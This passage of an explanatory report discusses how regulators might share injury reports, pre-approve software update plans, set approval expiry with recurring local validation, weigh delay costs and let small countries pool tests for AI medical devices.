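Every authority that accepts the approval should promptly receive each injury report, along with the software version and the number of users. Suppose a fault injures one user in 10,000, and five countries have 10,000 users each. Each country can expect about one injury, which officials may dismiss as a coincidence. Five similar reports would be much harder to dismiss if the same officials saw them all.

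Tesla's monthly reports to the Dutch authority are a partial precedent, although it is unclear how well that arrangement covers other countries. Authorities would also need common definitions, since EMA notes that a regulator may need extra safety data if it suspects that doctors abroad report side effects differently. The costs include translation, protecting patients' data and paying people to read the reports. Companies may worry that an incident will bring bad publicity before anyone knows what caused it.

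### Approving software changes in advance

An approval based on one version may not hold for the next. In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new application for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

A plan has three parts, which the FDA kept in the August 2025 version of its guidance. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It must set the pass marks beforehand.

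For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on scans might plan to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The company could commit to releasing an update only if the program still finds at least 90% of strokes in a separate test and clears as many healthy patients as before. An update that meets these conditions would not need a new application. If the new version found only 88%, or the company wanted to use it on children, the plan would not cover the change, and the company would probably need to return to the FDA.

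The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. It also recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. These summaries would help a receiving authority. If another company later seeks clearance by comparing its product with the cleared one, it must use the version from before the planned changes. This makes it harder for a series of small changes to lower the standard for later products.

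Few devices have such plans so far. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA has shown that it can approve these plans, but there is little experience of how well they work across many products.

FDA approval of an update plan doesn't guarantee that each update will suit patients in another country. A British approved body that accepted such a plan could ask the company to test each update on a stored set of British cases before release. This would cost little once the set existed, but it could delay an urgent security fix, so the rules should let the company release such fixes first and test them afterwards.

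### Expiry and recurring local validation

A product can become less accurate even if nobody changes the software, because patients, equipment and treatments change. An approval should therefore have an expiry date, as Utah's one-year agreement did. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025), the FDA noted that tests on past data can give a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

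Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation, in which each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it silently on current patients and tune it with the results. After launch, the hospital would repeat the checks at regular intervals. Companies that run machine-learning products at scale already monitor and update them this way.

The proposal is most persuasive for models that use "operational inputs", data about how staff deliver care, such as when they order a test. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model predicting hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how.

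They also suggest that external validation may not be necessary at all, which seems too strong. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would need about seven months to collect the 139 in the example above, so it could hardly test every product on the market. Results from other hospitals can show which products are worth testing and how much their performance tends to vary.

Repeated checks take staff time, and a useful product could lose its approval because nobody completed the paperwork. To avoid this, the authority could extend the approval automatically if the monitoring data arrived on time and showed no decline.

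### The cost of delay

The strongest objection to local testing is that it makes patients wait for a good product. ICH E5 exists partly for this reason. EMA warns that extensively repeating trials can delay new therapies and waste resources, so regulators should request only the data they need to judge whether foreign results apply.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the product is to fail and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose a product would prevent 20 serious harms a month if it works locally, but has a 10% chance of instead causing 100 a month, unnoticed for two years. Launching it without waiting for a six-month study would prevent an average of 108 harms during those six months (90% of 120) but cause an average of 240 over two years (10% of 2,400). The study is therefore worth the wait if it would reliably detect the failure. If the chance of failure is only 2%,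 launching immediately would prevent about 118 harms and cause 48, so waiting does more harm than good.

An authority can also reduce the delay by letting patients use the product during the test while a professional checks each decision. This works only where there are enough professionals, and the places that would benefit most from automation often have the fewest.

### Small countries and local firms

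Local tests are especially burdensome for small countries. A country with 50 new cases of a disease a year would need almost three years to find 139. Individual hospitals in large countries have the same problem. People interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted that every health setting could sustain the work, including the clinicians' time it would require.

Neighbouring countries could run one test together. Five countries with 28 cases each would have 140, just enough for the calculation above. They would need to publish each country's results as well as the total. If the program found 95% of cases in four countries and 70% in the fifth, the pooled figure would still be 90%. Twenty-eight cases per country would probably be enough to reveal a gap that large, but not a gap of five percentage points.

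Lighter checks for low-risk products would save money too, although people will disagree about which products are low-risk. For example, software that writes up clinic conversations could cause a death by leaving out a patient's allergy, even though it may look like an office tool.

Governments might also use local tests to protect their own companies. Even a rule that applies to everyone can favour a domestic firm that already has local data. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for each test, holding domestic products to the same pass marks and setting a deadline for the decision.

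ICH E5 restricts unnecessary requests for bridging studies but still allows some. Regulators with little experience of foreign data may ask for one even when a medicine is unlikely to behave differently in their population. This could be reasonable caution or protection for local industry, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

Experts also disagree about what to assume before anyone has local data. Under ICH E5, a regulator can skip the local study if the medicine and the two regions meet certain conditions, whereas Youssef and colleagues want a pilot phase even when the populations look similar. For software that depends on hospital routines, a pilot phase seems the better default.

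A clinic with no radiologist faces a harder choice. It might reasonably accept an X-ray program on weaker evidence than a large hospital would, because its patients' X-rays may otherwise go unread. Critics could reply that this gives the least-tested products to the poorest patients, who may also find it hardest to get compensation if something goes wrong.
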